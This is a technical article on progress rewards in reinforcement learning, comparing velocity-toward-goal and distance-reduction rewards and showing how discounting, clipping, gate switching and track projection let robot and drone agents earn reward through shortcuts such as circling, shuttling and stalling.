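# Progress rewards in reinforcement learning: paying for velocity, paying for reduced distance, and the shortcuts each allows

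## Why designers pay an agent for progress

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a progress reward at every step for getting closer to a goal, instead of a single reward on arrival. Designers use progress rewards to train walking machines, wheeled robots and robot arms, because an agent that receives nothing until it succeeds may never succeed. They usually compute the reward from either the agent's velocity toward the goal or the decrease in its distance to the goal. In theory the two give nearly the same number, but they differ once a designer clips the number, rescales it or measures it in the wrong frame of reference. An agent can then collect a lot of reward without getting closer to the goal.

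Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error, and the learner is called the agent. In the example used here, the agent is a robot, small enough to treat as a point, on a flat floor 5 m from a goal. Fifty times a second, it observes its state (where it is, how fast it is moving and where the goal is) and picks an action, in this case a direction and a speed. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The robot travels at 1 m/s, so it moves 2 cm per step and takes 250 steps, or five seconds, to reach the goal in a straight line. These numbers stay the same throughout, except where an example changes the robot's speed.

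One run, from the start until the robot arrives or time runs out, makes an episode. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. For the point robot, γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 on the 250th step adds 0.99²⁴⁹, about 0.08, to the return counted from the start. If the robot takes 500 steps, the same reward adds less than 0.007. Discounting therefore makes a quick arrival better than a slow one when the only reward is for arriving. It also makes the agent short-sighted. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the robot looks ahead very roughly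 100 steps, or two seconds, while the goal is five seconds away.

### When only arrival pays

The most faithful reward for this task is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. This is a sparse reward, meaning that the agent receives it only when it completes the task. The robot can't earn it without doing what the designer wants, but it has to reach the goal once by accident before it has anything to learn from.

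To estimate the odds of that accident, suppose the untrained robot moves 2 cm in a new random direction at every step. Because random steps mostly cancel, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after n steps is 2 cm × √n. That distance reaches 5 m after (500/2)² = 62,500 steps, and those 5 m could be in any direction. The walk would take nearly 21 minutes, whereas driving straight to the goal takes five seconds. If the episode stops after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, the typical distance is 63 cm. The chance that such a walk ends at least a distance R from its start is about exp(−R²/(n s²)), where s is the length of a step. For R = 5 m, that is e⁻⁶²·⁵. Even counting walks that get that far and drift back, fewer than one episode in 10²⁶ would take the robot 5 m from its start, so a billion simulated episodes would almost certainly not include one.

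The figure depends heavily on how the robot moves at random, though. A robot that holds each random direction for a full second moves in strides of 1 m and typically ends up 4 or 5 m away after the same 20 seconds. It runs over a target 20 cm across in about one episode in a hundred, which is enough to start learning from. Adding a few walls to the open floor, or replacing the point robot with a seven-joint arm, would lower the odds again. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when the path to a reward is long and specific, random exploration is unlikely to find it in a reasonable time, and the agent may settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

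Until the first arrival the learning rule has nothing to work on. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps for every state s and action a an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get by taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at 0 and every step earns a reward of 0, the bracket equals 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0, so the correction is zero however long the robot wanders.

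Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control* analyses how the starting estimates affect early learning. If the agent is rewarded only on arrival, starting estimates of 0 make its behaviour purely random at first. Estimates above 0 push it toward untried actions, because each fruitless try lowers the estimate for that action, while estimates below 0 keep it circling among familiar states. In a simulated 20-by-20-square maze with start and goal in opposite corners, higher starting values helped the robot find the goal sooner, but it kept exploring and took longer routes in later trials. Raising the starting estimates can therefore make the search more thorough without changing the reward, but uniform values don't indicate which way to search.

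*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that under a sparse reward, all failed attempts have the same total. An attempt that ended 20 cm short of the goal counts the same as one that set off in the wrong direction, so failures give the agent no hint about how to improve. When an attempt does succeed, the agent still has to work out which of several hundred moves contributed to the success.

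### Adding a reward for getting closer

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical form, in which the result is still judged by the original objective. The agent, however, maximises the sum of the two rewards, and in general the policy with the largest sum is not guaranteed to be the best at the task. Bahrpeyma identifies one family of shaping rewards that does have this guarantee, those equal to the discounted change in a fixed number assigned to each state.

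The most obvious shaping reward for a task with a destination is a progress reward, which pays the agent at each step for apparent movement toward the goal. With this reward, some of the point robot's steps earn more than others within the first second of the first episode, so the bracket in the Q-learning rule is no longer zero and the agent can compare steps. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for robots that handle objects. A signal at the end shows whether the robot completed the task, but not whether a given action moved the work forward, made no difference or undid something already done.

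A progress reward is a proxy for success. It measures something that usually accompanies success, such as getting closer to a goal, and the designer relies on that connection. A robot that keeps getting closer to its goal will reach it in an open room, but in a building, the spot closest to the goal may be on the wrong side of a wall.

Matignon and colleagues ran into this in their maze. They replaced the arrival reward with a penalty at every step equal to the square of the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns as if there were no walls. They call this a progress estimator, although it rewards being near the goal rather than moving nearer. After a few trials the robot began to unlearn, because dead ends close to the goal had become attractive. It could get out of them early on, when it explored a lot, but later, leaving meant taking several unattractive steps in a row, which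 seldom happened. They then tried a reward that faded with distance from the goal. When the reward extended about six steps from the goal, the robot learned faster and did not unlearn. When it extended about ten steps, and so covered more of the dead ends, the unlearning came back after some 80 trials.

Walls are a simple case because a designer with a map could measure the distance along the corridors instead. For tasks such as folding a shirt or clearing a table, there may be no distance to measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress is harder to judge than success because it depends on the task and on what has already happened, so a single camera image may not be enough. They add that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate measure of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot as it moves.

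### Matarić's progress estimators

The idea of rewarding progress is at least three decades old. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), Matarić proposed using "progress estimators" to build knowledge of a task into the reward. Her MIT thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), describes the method and the experiments in detail.

The experiments used up to four small wheeled robots at a time, which had to find pucks on the floor and carry them to a home area. Matarić had programmed each robot to wander safely, move apart from the others, head home and rest, and the robots had to learn when to use each of these four behaviours. Four yes-or-no conditions (carrying a puck, being at home, having another robot close by, and night-time on an internal clock) made 16 situations, so there were 64 values to learn, one for each behaviour in each situation.

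She also argued that progress rewards reduce the influence of lucky successes. Suppose a robot carrying a puck enters the home area by accident while avoiding an obstacle. If the only reward is for getting home, obstacle avoidance gets the credit, and the robot needs many more trips to learn that its direction mattered. Her homing estimator was meant to counter this. It switched on when a robot grasped a puck, rewarded the robot for getting nearer home, penalized it for getting farther away, and gave no reward if the distance did not change. An accidental arrival then had little influence compared with the steady reward for heading the right way. Another estimator rewarded a robot for increasing its distance from a neighbour that was too close, and penalized it when the distance failed to grow. If a behaviour made no progress for a set time, the robot dropped it and tried another.

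Matarić compared three reward schemes in 60 trials of 15 minutes each, 20 per scheme. She derived the best policy by hand and scored each scheme by how much of that policy the robots learned. They learned at most a third of it with a single reward for delivering a puck, and at least half with rewards and penalties for several events, such as grasping a puck or dropping one in the wrong place. They learned at least two thirds when she also added the two progress estimators.

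The ordering makes the effect of the progress rewards look clearer than it is. The robots with the single reward used Q-learning, while all the others used a simpler rule that added up the rewards for each pairing of situation and behaviour, so the step from a third to a half mixes a change of reward with a change of algorithm. The step from a half to two thirds is a fairer test, but the progress estimators also cut short behaviours that were getting nowhere, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the rewards. Still, the details fit her account. The situations that involved looking for pucks, for which she had no progress estimator, took longer to learn than those that involved carrying one. The estimators also worked even though radio delays often gave the robots wrong information about their own position.

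These robots could only choose among ready-made behaviours, which probably helped. A robot that can only wander, disperse, go home or rest has few ways to collect a homing reward without going home, while an agent that chooses its own velocity 50 times a second has many more.

### Two measures and four shortcuts

The point robot is at position x and the goal is at position g. The distance between them is d = |g − x|, which is 5 m at the start. The unit vector u = (g − x)/d points from the robot to the goal, and v is the robot's velocity vector.

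A designer can compute progress as the robot's previous distance to the goal minus its current distance, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, which gives 2 cm for a step straight toward the goal. Another option is the component of the robot's velocity toward the goal, v · u, which gives 1 m/s for the same step.

Depending on how the designer turns velocity or reduced distance into a reward, an agent may find one of four ways to earn it without doing the task. It shuttles when it goes back and forth over the same stretch of floor and collects the reward for each approach. It circles when it follows a closed path that returns it to its starting point with a net gain in reward, as an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle did in a well-known experiment. It stalls when it stops or slows down short of the goal because going on would lose more reward than it would gain. It lingers when it stays close to the goal without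 finishing because every further step there earns reward and arriving would end the reward.

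## Paying for the reduction in distance

When a designer pays the agent the fall in its distance as it stands, negative values included, the result is a signed distance reward. If d(t) is the distance to the goal in metres after t steps, the next step earns

r = d(t) − d(t+1)

The point robot earns 0.02 for a step straight toward the goal, loses 0.02 for a step straight away from it, and earns nothing for standing still.

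Over an episode of T steps, nearly everything in the sum cancels:

[d(0) − d(1)] + [d(1) − d(2)] + … + [d(T−1) − d(T)] = d(0) − d(T)

When the rewards are added up, every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The undiscounted total is the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the agent did in between. If the robot drives straight to the goal from 5 m away, it collects 250 × 0.02 = 5. If it first drives 3 m to a point off to one side, 4 m from the goal, it earns 1 on that leg and 4 on the straight drive to the goal. If it first backs away 1 m, it loses 1 and then earns 6 on the way in. The total is 5 each time.

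With this reward, failed attempts no longer get the same total. A robot that stops 20 cm short of the goal collects 4.8, while one that ends up 2 m farther away than it started collects −2. The robot can collect the full 5 only if it is at the goal when the episode ends. However, the undiscounted total doesn't favor faster attempts, because it is 5 whether the robot takes five seconds or an hour.

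### The charge hidden in the discount

With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The distance d(1) enters the first step's reward with weight −1 and the second step's reward with weight γ, which leaves −(1 − γ) d(1). The same happens to d(2) one step later, with everything multiplied by another γ. The full sum is

G = d(0) − (1 − γ) [d(1) + γ d(2) + … + γᵀ⁻² d(T−1)] − γᵀ⁻¹ d(T)

One can read this as the starting distance, 5 m, minus a deduction at every step of 1 − γ, or 1%, of the remaining distance, and a final deduction of whatever distance is left at the end. Later deductions count for less. At 5 m from the goal, the deduction is 5 cm per step, more than the 2 cm the robot gains by moving. If the robot never moves, the deductions add up to exactly the starting distance, so its total is zero.

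For the point robot with γ = 0.99, the totals come out as follows.

| Route to the goal | Time | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, at 2 m/s | 2.5 s | 5 | 2.9 |
| Straight, at 1 m/s | 5 s | 5 | 1.8 |
| Straight, at 0.5 m/s | 10 s | 5 | 1.0 |
| By way of the point to one side, at 1 m/s | 7 s | 5 | 1.0 |
| Backing away for 1 m first, at 1 m/s | 7 s | 5 | 0.4 |

On a straight line, then, the hidden penalty favours speed. But it penalises being far from the goal, which isn't quite the same as taking a long time. The two detours last equally long, but the one that gets near the goal early earns more than twice as much reward. A robot that goes straight to the goal at half speed also earns more than one that backs up for a metre and arrives three seconds sooner. If the only reward were for arriving, the robot that backs up would earn more.

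The starting distance is fixed, so the agent can only influence the charge. In a long episode, maximising the discounted signed distance reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of distances. The reward closely resembles the distance penalty that drew Matignon and colleagues' maze robot into dead ends. Replacing d(t+1) with γ d(t+1) removes the charge: the discounted sum becomes d(0) − γᵀ d(T), and every route in the table earns 5. This is potential-based shaping, and any preference for speed then comes from the task's own reward.

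A push towards speed is usually unwelcome in crowd simulation, because animators want virtual pedestrians to walk at a comfortable pace, about 1.3 m/s. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) calculated the return of an agent that walks 8 m in a straight line at a constant speed of up to 2 m/s. The agent receives 1 for each metre of progress and 10 on arrival, with γ = 0.99 and 12 steps a second. It loses a small amount of reward at every step, and a further amount at every step when its speed differs from 1.33 m/s. If the weight on this speed penalty is below about 0.09, the return is highest at the maximum speed of 2 m/s. Most of the incentive to walk faster comes from the arrival reward. With these settings, its discounted value rises from about 4.8 at 1.33 m/s to 6.2 at 2 m/s, while that of the progress rewards rises from about 5.7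 to 6.4.

A year later the group looked for a progress reward that would leave the preferred speed alone. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model in which a walker uses e_s + e_w v² joules per second for each kilogram of body weight, where v is the speed, e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26. Walking slowly wastes energy on merely being upright for longer, and walking fast wastes it on motion. The cheapest speed per metre is √(e_s/e_w), or 1.33 m/s. They charged the agent for its energy and paid it c for each metre of progress:

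reward per second = −e_s − e_w v² + c v

Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to c times the distance at any speed, so 1.33 m/s remains best. With discounting, the best speed depends on γ, except at one value of c that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found, 2√(e_s e_w), or about 3.35. At that value the reward per second equals −e_w (v − 1.33)², which is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at every other speed, so no weighting of early and late seconds can make another speed better. Discounting can slow the agent down if c is smaller and speed it up if c is larger.

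Their training runs agree with the analysis when c = 0. In five simulated scenes, including a corridor and a narrow opening, agents that were penalized for using energy but not rewarded for progress ended up standing still. Their scores, which add the energy used to the estimated energy needed to finish the journey, were between 450 and 463, where lower is better. With the progress term, scores were between 67 and 108. In another test, agents first learned to walk to their goals and then trained on energy alone. They soon stopped walking with γ = 0.99 but kept going with γ = 1, which is good evidence that discounting caused them to stop.

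### Courses with many goals

Racing drones must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible, so a bias towards speed does no harm here. The objective is lap time, but this is known only after the drone completes a lap. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) therefore replaces it with a gate progress reward, the reduction in the distance to the centre of the next gate.

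The problem arises when the drone passes a gate and the next one becomes the target. Suppose the point robot has a second goal 5 m beyond the first. When the target switches, the robot's distance to it jumps from about 0 to 5 m, and a program that simply subtracts the new distance from the old one gives a reward of −5 for that step. The discounted rewards on the next leg add up to only 1.8, so crossing lowers the robot's return by about 3.2, and the best policy stops just short of the first goal. Even without discounting, the robot would collect a total of 5 for reaching two goals, the same as for reaching one, because the rewards still sum to the first distance minus the last.

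Keeping the old gate as the target causes the opposite problem, because every metre flown past it counts as moving away. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, encountered this in a controller that uses no learning. Many times a second, the controller simulates a large number of possible control sequences a short way into the future, scores each by its progress towards the gate, and flies a weighted average of them. If a simulated flight passes the gate partway through and the rest is still scored against that gate, the drone stays close to the gate it has just reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose the target separately for each simulated position.

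That fix needed two more. The step at which the simulated flight crossed the gate could change from the third to the fifth between one calculation and the next, which risked making the controller unstable. They now register a crossing only if the corresponding position in the previous calculation was in front of the gate. When most of the simulated positions lay beyond the gate, the pull of the next gate could also disrupt the drone's passage through the current one, so they added a penalty for straying from the gate's centre when close to it. Their score also uses squared distances. The intermediate terms cancel in a sum, as they do with plain distances, but moving from 10 m to 9 m earns 19 while the last metre earns 1, so the pull weakens as the drone gets close.

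In a learning system the cure is simple: measure both distances to the same gate. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), the progress term for step k is

b₁ (|g(k) − p(k−1)| − |g(k) − p(k)|)

where p is the drone's position, g(k) is the centre of the gate that counts as the target at step k, and b₁ is a weight. On the step when the drone passes a gate, a fixed reward of 10 replaces the progress term, and a collision brings −4. Because the cancelling now happens separately on each leg, a clean lap pays roughly the total length of the straight lines between gates, whatever curves the drone flies. This leaves the drone free to find a faster line than the straight one. It also means that a closed path, the lap, earns a net reward every time round. That is harmless only because the gates count in a fixed order, so that the drone can't earn it without racing.

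Setting the progress reward to zero around the switch is another way out. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, trained a drone to turn camera images directly into motor commands. They placed an invisible virtual gate some way before each real one and another some way behind it, to allow for the thickness of the gate and the size of the drone. The reward at each step is

5 (|p(t−1)| − |p(t)|) − rate penalty + 30 × gate reward

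Here p is the drone's position relative to the next gate's front virtual gate, and the rate penalty discourages fast spinning. The progress term is zero between the two virtual gates, so the jump in distance does not affect the reward. The gate reward is 1 for a crossing at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, and it also applies to the virtual gates. A perfect crossing therefore earns as much reward as 6 m of progress, which gives the drone a strong incentive to keep going between the virtual gates.

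Verraest and colleagues write that any path towards the next gate gives the same accumulated return. This is exactly true only without discounting, and they train with γ = 0.997 at 90 steps a second. Over a 10 m leg, the total discounted progress reward, before multiplying by its weight of 5, is about 8.8 at 10 m/s and 7.7 at 5 m/s. This difference is useful in drone racing because it adds to the incentive to fly fast.

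Sometimes even a racing team wants less speed. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where it beat the other AI teams and three human world champions. Their progress reward also measures both distances to one gate, but it has a ceiling:

λ min(|p(k−1) − g(k)| − |p(k) − g(k)|, v_max Δt)

The weight λ scales the reward, v_max is a speed set by the designer, and Δt is the length of a step, which is 0.01 s in their simulator. With v_max at 10 m/s, a step can earn reward for at most 10 cm of progress. A drone that flies straight at the gate at 20 m/s therefore earns the same reward per second as one at 10 m/s, and half as much per metre of the course. The progress term gives it no reason to accept the extra risk of flying faster, although it would still collect a bonus for passing gates sooner. The team used the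 10 m/s ceiling for the two slowest of its six competition networks. For three of the faster ones it set v_max to 99 m/s, which effectively removed the ceiling, since the drone reached 28 m/s on the track.

The ceiling applies only to gains. A retreat at 20 m/s is penalized for the full 20 cm per step, so the drone can't increase its total reward by backing off and approaching again. A limit on losses could make that possible.

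Green, Xing and colleagues built a different condition into the reward. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026), one drone controller receives its exact position and speed relative to the gates, and another has to find the gates in camera images. The first earns the plain signed distance reward. For the second the reward is

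λ [ρ max(d(t−1) − d(t), 0) + min(d(t−1) − d(t), 0)]

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the camera lines up with the gate. Only one of the two terms in the brackets can differ from zero. If the drone gains ground, it earns the gain times ρ, and if it loses ground, it pays in full. A drone that flew 5 m towards a gate with ρ = 0.5 throughout would earn 2.5 instead of 5, before the weight λ. If it backed away for a metre and returned, it would lose 1 and get back 0.5. So the reward no longer depends only on where the drone starts and finishes, and the dependence on the route works against moving back and forth.

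Green and colleagues calculate ρ from the direction of the camera and the gate's axis, which is perpendicular to the plane of the gate. A drone that approaches at 60° to this axis and looks straight at the gate has ρ = 0.5, while a drone far off to one side whose camera is parallel to the axis has ρ = 1, even if the gate is near the edge of its picture or outside it. The factor therefore favours a square approach as well as a good view. Bahnam and colleagues instead use a separate penalty when the next gate is more than 60° from the camera's axis, and their progress reward doesn't depend on the camera. Verraest and colleagues gave no reward for looking at the gates, but their drone still learned to point its camera at them, which makes sense because it had nothing else to steer by.

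### Progress along a centre line

On a car circuit the finish line is also the start line, so the straight-line distance to the finish tells a car almost nothing. Designers measure distance along the track instead. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) sets out the usual method: project the car onto a line that represents the track, meaning find the point of the line that belongs to the car's position, and pay the car for the change in that point's position along the line. If s(t) is the distance along the centre line at step t, the reward is

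r = s(t) − s(t−1)

which *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) uses in just this form. The sum cancels as before and leaves the distance covered along the track.

*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári et al., 2025) connects this reward to how racing drivers judge themselves. Drivers who try a new line through a corner look at the dashboard to see whether they have gained or lost time against a reference lap. Let the reference lap be a drive along the centre line at a constant speed V. After t seconds, a car at position s is t − s/V seconds behind it. Each step changes the gap by Δt − Δs/V, where Δt is the duration of the step and Δs is the distance covered along the centre line. Since Δt and V are constant, the car closes the gap fastest by covering the most centre line per step. Bári et al. add penalties for turning back,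 leaving the track and making too little progress within a certain time.

A car can earn the reward without driving on the centre line, and in a bend it earns more per metre driven by keeping to the inside. Where the centre line has a radius of 10 m, a car 4 m to the inside drives only 6 m for every 10 m of progress it is rewarded for. This is ordinary good driving up to the edge of the road and corner cutting beyond it, but the reward is calculated the same way in both cases. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) therefore adds a separate penalty equal to the time the agent has spent with at least three tyres off the track, multiplied by its speed. In effect, this penalises the agent for each metre it drives off the course.

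A worse problem arises when the nearest point on the centre line jumps. For example, a hairpin's centre line might run up one straight, around a half-circle of radius 10 m, and back down a parallel straight 20 m from the first. A car leaves the road 50 m before the bend and heads across the grass towards the other straight. For the first 10 m, its nearest point stays on the first straight and it earns nothing. When it crosses the middle, the nearest point jumps to the other straight, and the car earns 50 + 31 + 50 = 131 m of progress within a few centimetres. It loses the 131 m if it turns around and crosses back, so the sum still cancels, but if it drives on, it keeps the reward for a stretch of track it never drove.

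A sudden drop in measured progress can do as much damage as a sudden gain. In *Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2022), a drone flies among obstacles from one waypoint to the next, and its progress is the distance along a guiding path to the point nearest the drone. In some places, two or more points on the path are equally near, so measured progress can jump backward. If that happens, the drone may never learn to fly through all the waypoints, because the correct route includes a large penalty.

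A program can prevent such jumps by searching for the nearest point only within a few metres of the previous one. It still needs a rule for the start line, where the distance along the track drops from a full lap to zero. Subtracting the previous distance from the current one would penalize the car by a whole lap for crossing the line, which is the gate problem again. ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a racing simulator, avoids this by treating the waypoints as a closed loop and rewarding the forward distance along it since the last step.

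Drones can avoid the search altogether, because the next gate already determines which part of the course they are on. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) carries the centre-line reward over from cars to drones by joining the centres of successive gates with straight lines. The drone's position along the present line is

s(p) = (p − g₁) · (g₂ − g₁) / |g₂ − g₁|

where g₁ is the centre of the last gate and g₂ the centre of the next. However far the drone strays, it can't land on another part of the course.

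The projected reward differs slightly from a reward for reducing the distance to the gate. A drone level with the halfway point but 3 m to one side earns nothing for moving straight back to the line, whereas the distance reward would be positive. If the drone misses the gate and flies past it, s(p) keeps growing, so the projected reward stays positive, while the distance reward turns negative as the gate gets farther away. The projected reward therefore needs a rule that ends the episode or penalises the drone when it misses a gate.

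## Paying for velocity toward the goal

A signed distance reward compares two positions, one before the step and one after. A designer can instead reward the robot for how fast it is approaching the goal at a given moment. The usual formula is the velocity projection,

r = v · u, where u = (g − x)/d

Velocity toward the goal is the robot's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction of travel and the direction to the goal. At 1 m/s, the point robot earns a reward of 1 for driving straight at the goal, 0.5 for driving at 60° to that line, 0 for driving sideways and −1 for driving directly away.

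*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) uses this formula to teach a soccer robot called Bez to walk to a target as fast as it can. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) uses it for a four-legged robot, along with a reward of 400 for reaching the goal and penalties of 50 for getting stuck, 40 for running out of time and 10 for hitting something with its body.

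### The same total in continuous time

Suppose first that the robot moves smoothly rather than in steps. Its squared distance to the goal is d² = (g − x) · (g − x). The goal stays put and x changes at the rate v, so differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

2d × (rate of change of d) = −2 (g − x) · v

Dividing by 2d leaves −v · u on the right. The velocity projection is therefore exactly how fast the distance falls, on any path and at any speed, except at the goal itself, where u is undefined. Adding it up over an episode gives d(0) − d(T), the same total as the signed distance reward. The two rewards agree at every instant, so their discounted totals also match, and the velocity projection contains the same hidden penalty for being far from the goal.

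The two rewards have different units. When the point robot drives straight at the goal, it receives 0.02 per step from the distance reward and 1 per step from the velocity projection, or 5 and 250 in total. Multiplying the projection by the step length, 0.02 s, makes the two rewards equal. Without this factor, raising the control rate from 50 to 100 steps per second doubles the total velocity reward to 500, while the reward for arriving stays the same.

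The velocity reward is easier to handle when the target switches, as when a racing drone passes a gate. It never compares two distances, so the jump in distance to the target doesn't affect it, and only the direction u changes. A moving target is a problem, because v · u ignores the target's own velocity. If the goal retreats at 1 m/s and the robot follows at 1 m/s, the robot gets the full reward at every step although the distance stays at 5 m. The designer then has to use the robot's velocity relative to the goal.

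A robot's velocity can also sometimes be estimated when its position can't. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot directly on lawns, wood mulch and a hiking trail, where they had no tracking system. They estimated its velocity from its accelerometer and the motion of its legs, and the robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes.

Measurement errors affect the two rewards differently, though. In a distance reward, an error in one position raises one step's reward and lowers the next, so it cancels along with the intermediate distances, whereas velocity errors add up. If an estimator reads 0.05 m/s too high in the direction of the goal, a robot that stands still for 20 seconds is rewarded for a metre of progress. The estimator that Smith and colleagues used read too low, and rewards in the real world were much smaller than in simulation. The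 robot still learned to walk, which makes sense if the error mostly shrank the rewards for good and bad steps alike.

### What a finite step changes

The point robot moves 2 cm between one decision and the next, and the direction to the goal changes a little during the move. Let one step take it a distance a toward the goal and b sideways, both measured against the direction u at the start of the step. By Pythagoras, the new distance is

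√((d − a)² + b²) ≈ d − a + b²/(2d)

Suppose a robot at distance d from the goal moves a toward it and b sideways in one step. If the step is short compared with d, the distance falls by about a − b²/(2d). A reward that projects the velocity during the step onto the goal direction at the start of the step counts the full a, which is too much by about b²/(2d). The difference arises because sideways motion in a straight line takes the robot slightly outside the circle around the goal.

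If the program computes u after the move, from the new position, the error changes sign and the projection falls short of the true drop in distance by about the same amount. Averaging the two directions removes nearly all of the error. The signs of the errors are exact, so a projection that uses the direction from before the move is never less than the true drop in distance, and one that uses the direction from after the move is never more. On any path that ends where it began, the first reward therefore totals zero or more and the second totals zero or less.

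Take a robot that circles the goal at a constant distance R. If it always moved exactly sideways, it would drift outward, so it has to aim each 2 cm step slightly inward. The inward part of a step of length s is s²/(2R), and the robot collects that much at every step without getting any closer. As a share of the distance driven, this is s/(2R):

| Distance from the goal | Overpayment per 2 cm step | Share of path length | Overpayment per second |
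|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.2 mm | 1% | 1 cm |
| 0.1 m | 2 mm | 10% | 10 cm |

Each lap earns about 6 cm of false progress at either distance, but the smaller circle takes a tenth of the time. Circling at 10 cm earns reward a tenth as fast as driving straight at the goal, but it can continue indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward for circling is equivalent to about 0.2 m of progress, compared with about 0.1 m for driving the last 10 cm. Unless the agent gets a separate reward for arriving, the best policy is to circle.

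The error grows with the length of the step. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and makes 100 decisions a second moves 20 cm per step, so the 10% figure already applies at a distance of 1 m. Very close to the goal, the approximation fails and the error can be as large as the step. Suppose the point robot is 1 cm from the goal and drives 2 cm toward it. It ends up 1 cm beyond the goal, no closer than before, but the projection with the earlier direction rewards it for 2 cm of progress. It can then turn round and repeat this. Ending the episode when the robot comes within, say, 20 cm of the goal prevents this, and so does computing the reward by subtracting the measured distances.

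### Caps, directions and commanded speeds

The plain projection always pays more per second for going faster. Designers who want a particular speed usually put a ceiling on it. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, trained a low-cost four-legged robot to climb boxes twice its own height and jump gaps twice its own length. They placed a series of waypoints on each obstacle course and used the reward

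r = min(v · u, v_cmd)

where u points to the next waypoint and v_cmd is the speed they want. This is the ceiling from the racing drone's distance reward, written as a speed instead of a length per step, and here too retreat costs the full amount.

Other designers limit the losses too. Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, trained a robot with wheels on its legs to find its way through cities. Their dense reward is

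r = clip(v · u, 0, 0.5)/0.5

where clip sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 0.5 m/s to 0.5. Within 75 cm of the waypoint the robot simply earns 1. This is a one-sided reward, since backing away costs nothing, and a robot can exploit that by going back and forth. Lee and colleagues reduced this reward gradually and finished the training with a sparse one. They also penalised the robot for staying near places it had already visited, which makes repeated trips over the same ground less attractive.

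Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quadruped robot traversing 3D complex environments with limited perception*, penalised robots for moving back because, during training, robots that met a difficult obstacle tended to bounce back to where they had been and approach it again. They took the absolute value of the capped speed divided by the commanded speed, and multiplied it by a reward constant when the robot moved in the commanded direction and by a penalty constant when it moved back.

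A second variant ignores speed altogether. The direction-only reward is the cosine itself:

r = (v · u)/|v|

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, used the direction-only reward early in training a four-legged robot whose task was to be at a target when a six-second episode ended. The task reward is available only in the last second, so the robot has little to learn from at first. The direction-only reward gets the robot moving the right way and is permanently removed once the task reward reaches half its maximum. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) also includes this term, with a weight of 1.

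The cosine is the same at 1 cm/s as at 1 m/s. Over 5 m, the point robot collects it for 250 steps at 1 m/s and for 25,000 steps at 1 cm/s, so on its own the reward favours moving slowly. It is also undefined for a robot that stands still, so the program needs a rule for that case. Neither defect matters much in Rudin and colleagues' scheme, because the reward is removed by the time the robot could learn to exploit it.

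The third variant, velocity tracking, gives the robot a velocity to match. Its usual form is

r = exp(−|v_cmd − v|²/w²)

where v_cmd is now a vector with a direction as well as a speed, and the width w sets how much error the reward tolerates. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. Legged robots often learn to walk this way because an operator with a joystick, or a planning program, will later send them such commands. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) uses both families side by side: a small wheeled robot earns five times the reduction in its distance to the goal, while a four-legged robot and a humanoid earn a velocity-tracking reward with w = 0.5 m/s.

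Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s straight ahead, w is 0.5 m/s, and a wall blocks the robot. If the robot stands still, its error is 0.5 m/s and it earns exp(−0.5²/0.5²) = exp(−1), about 0.37, at every step.

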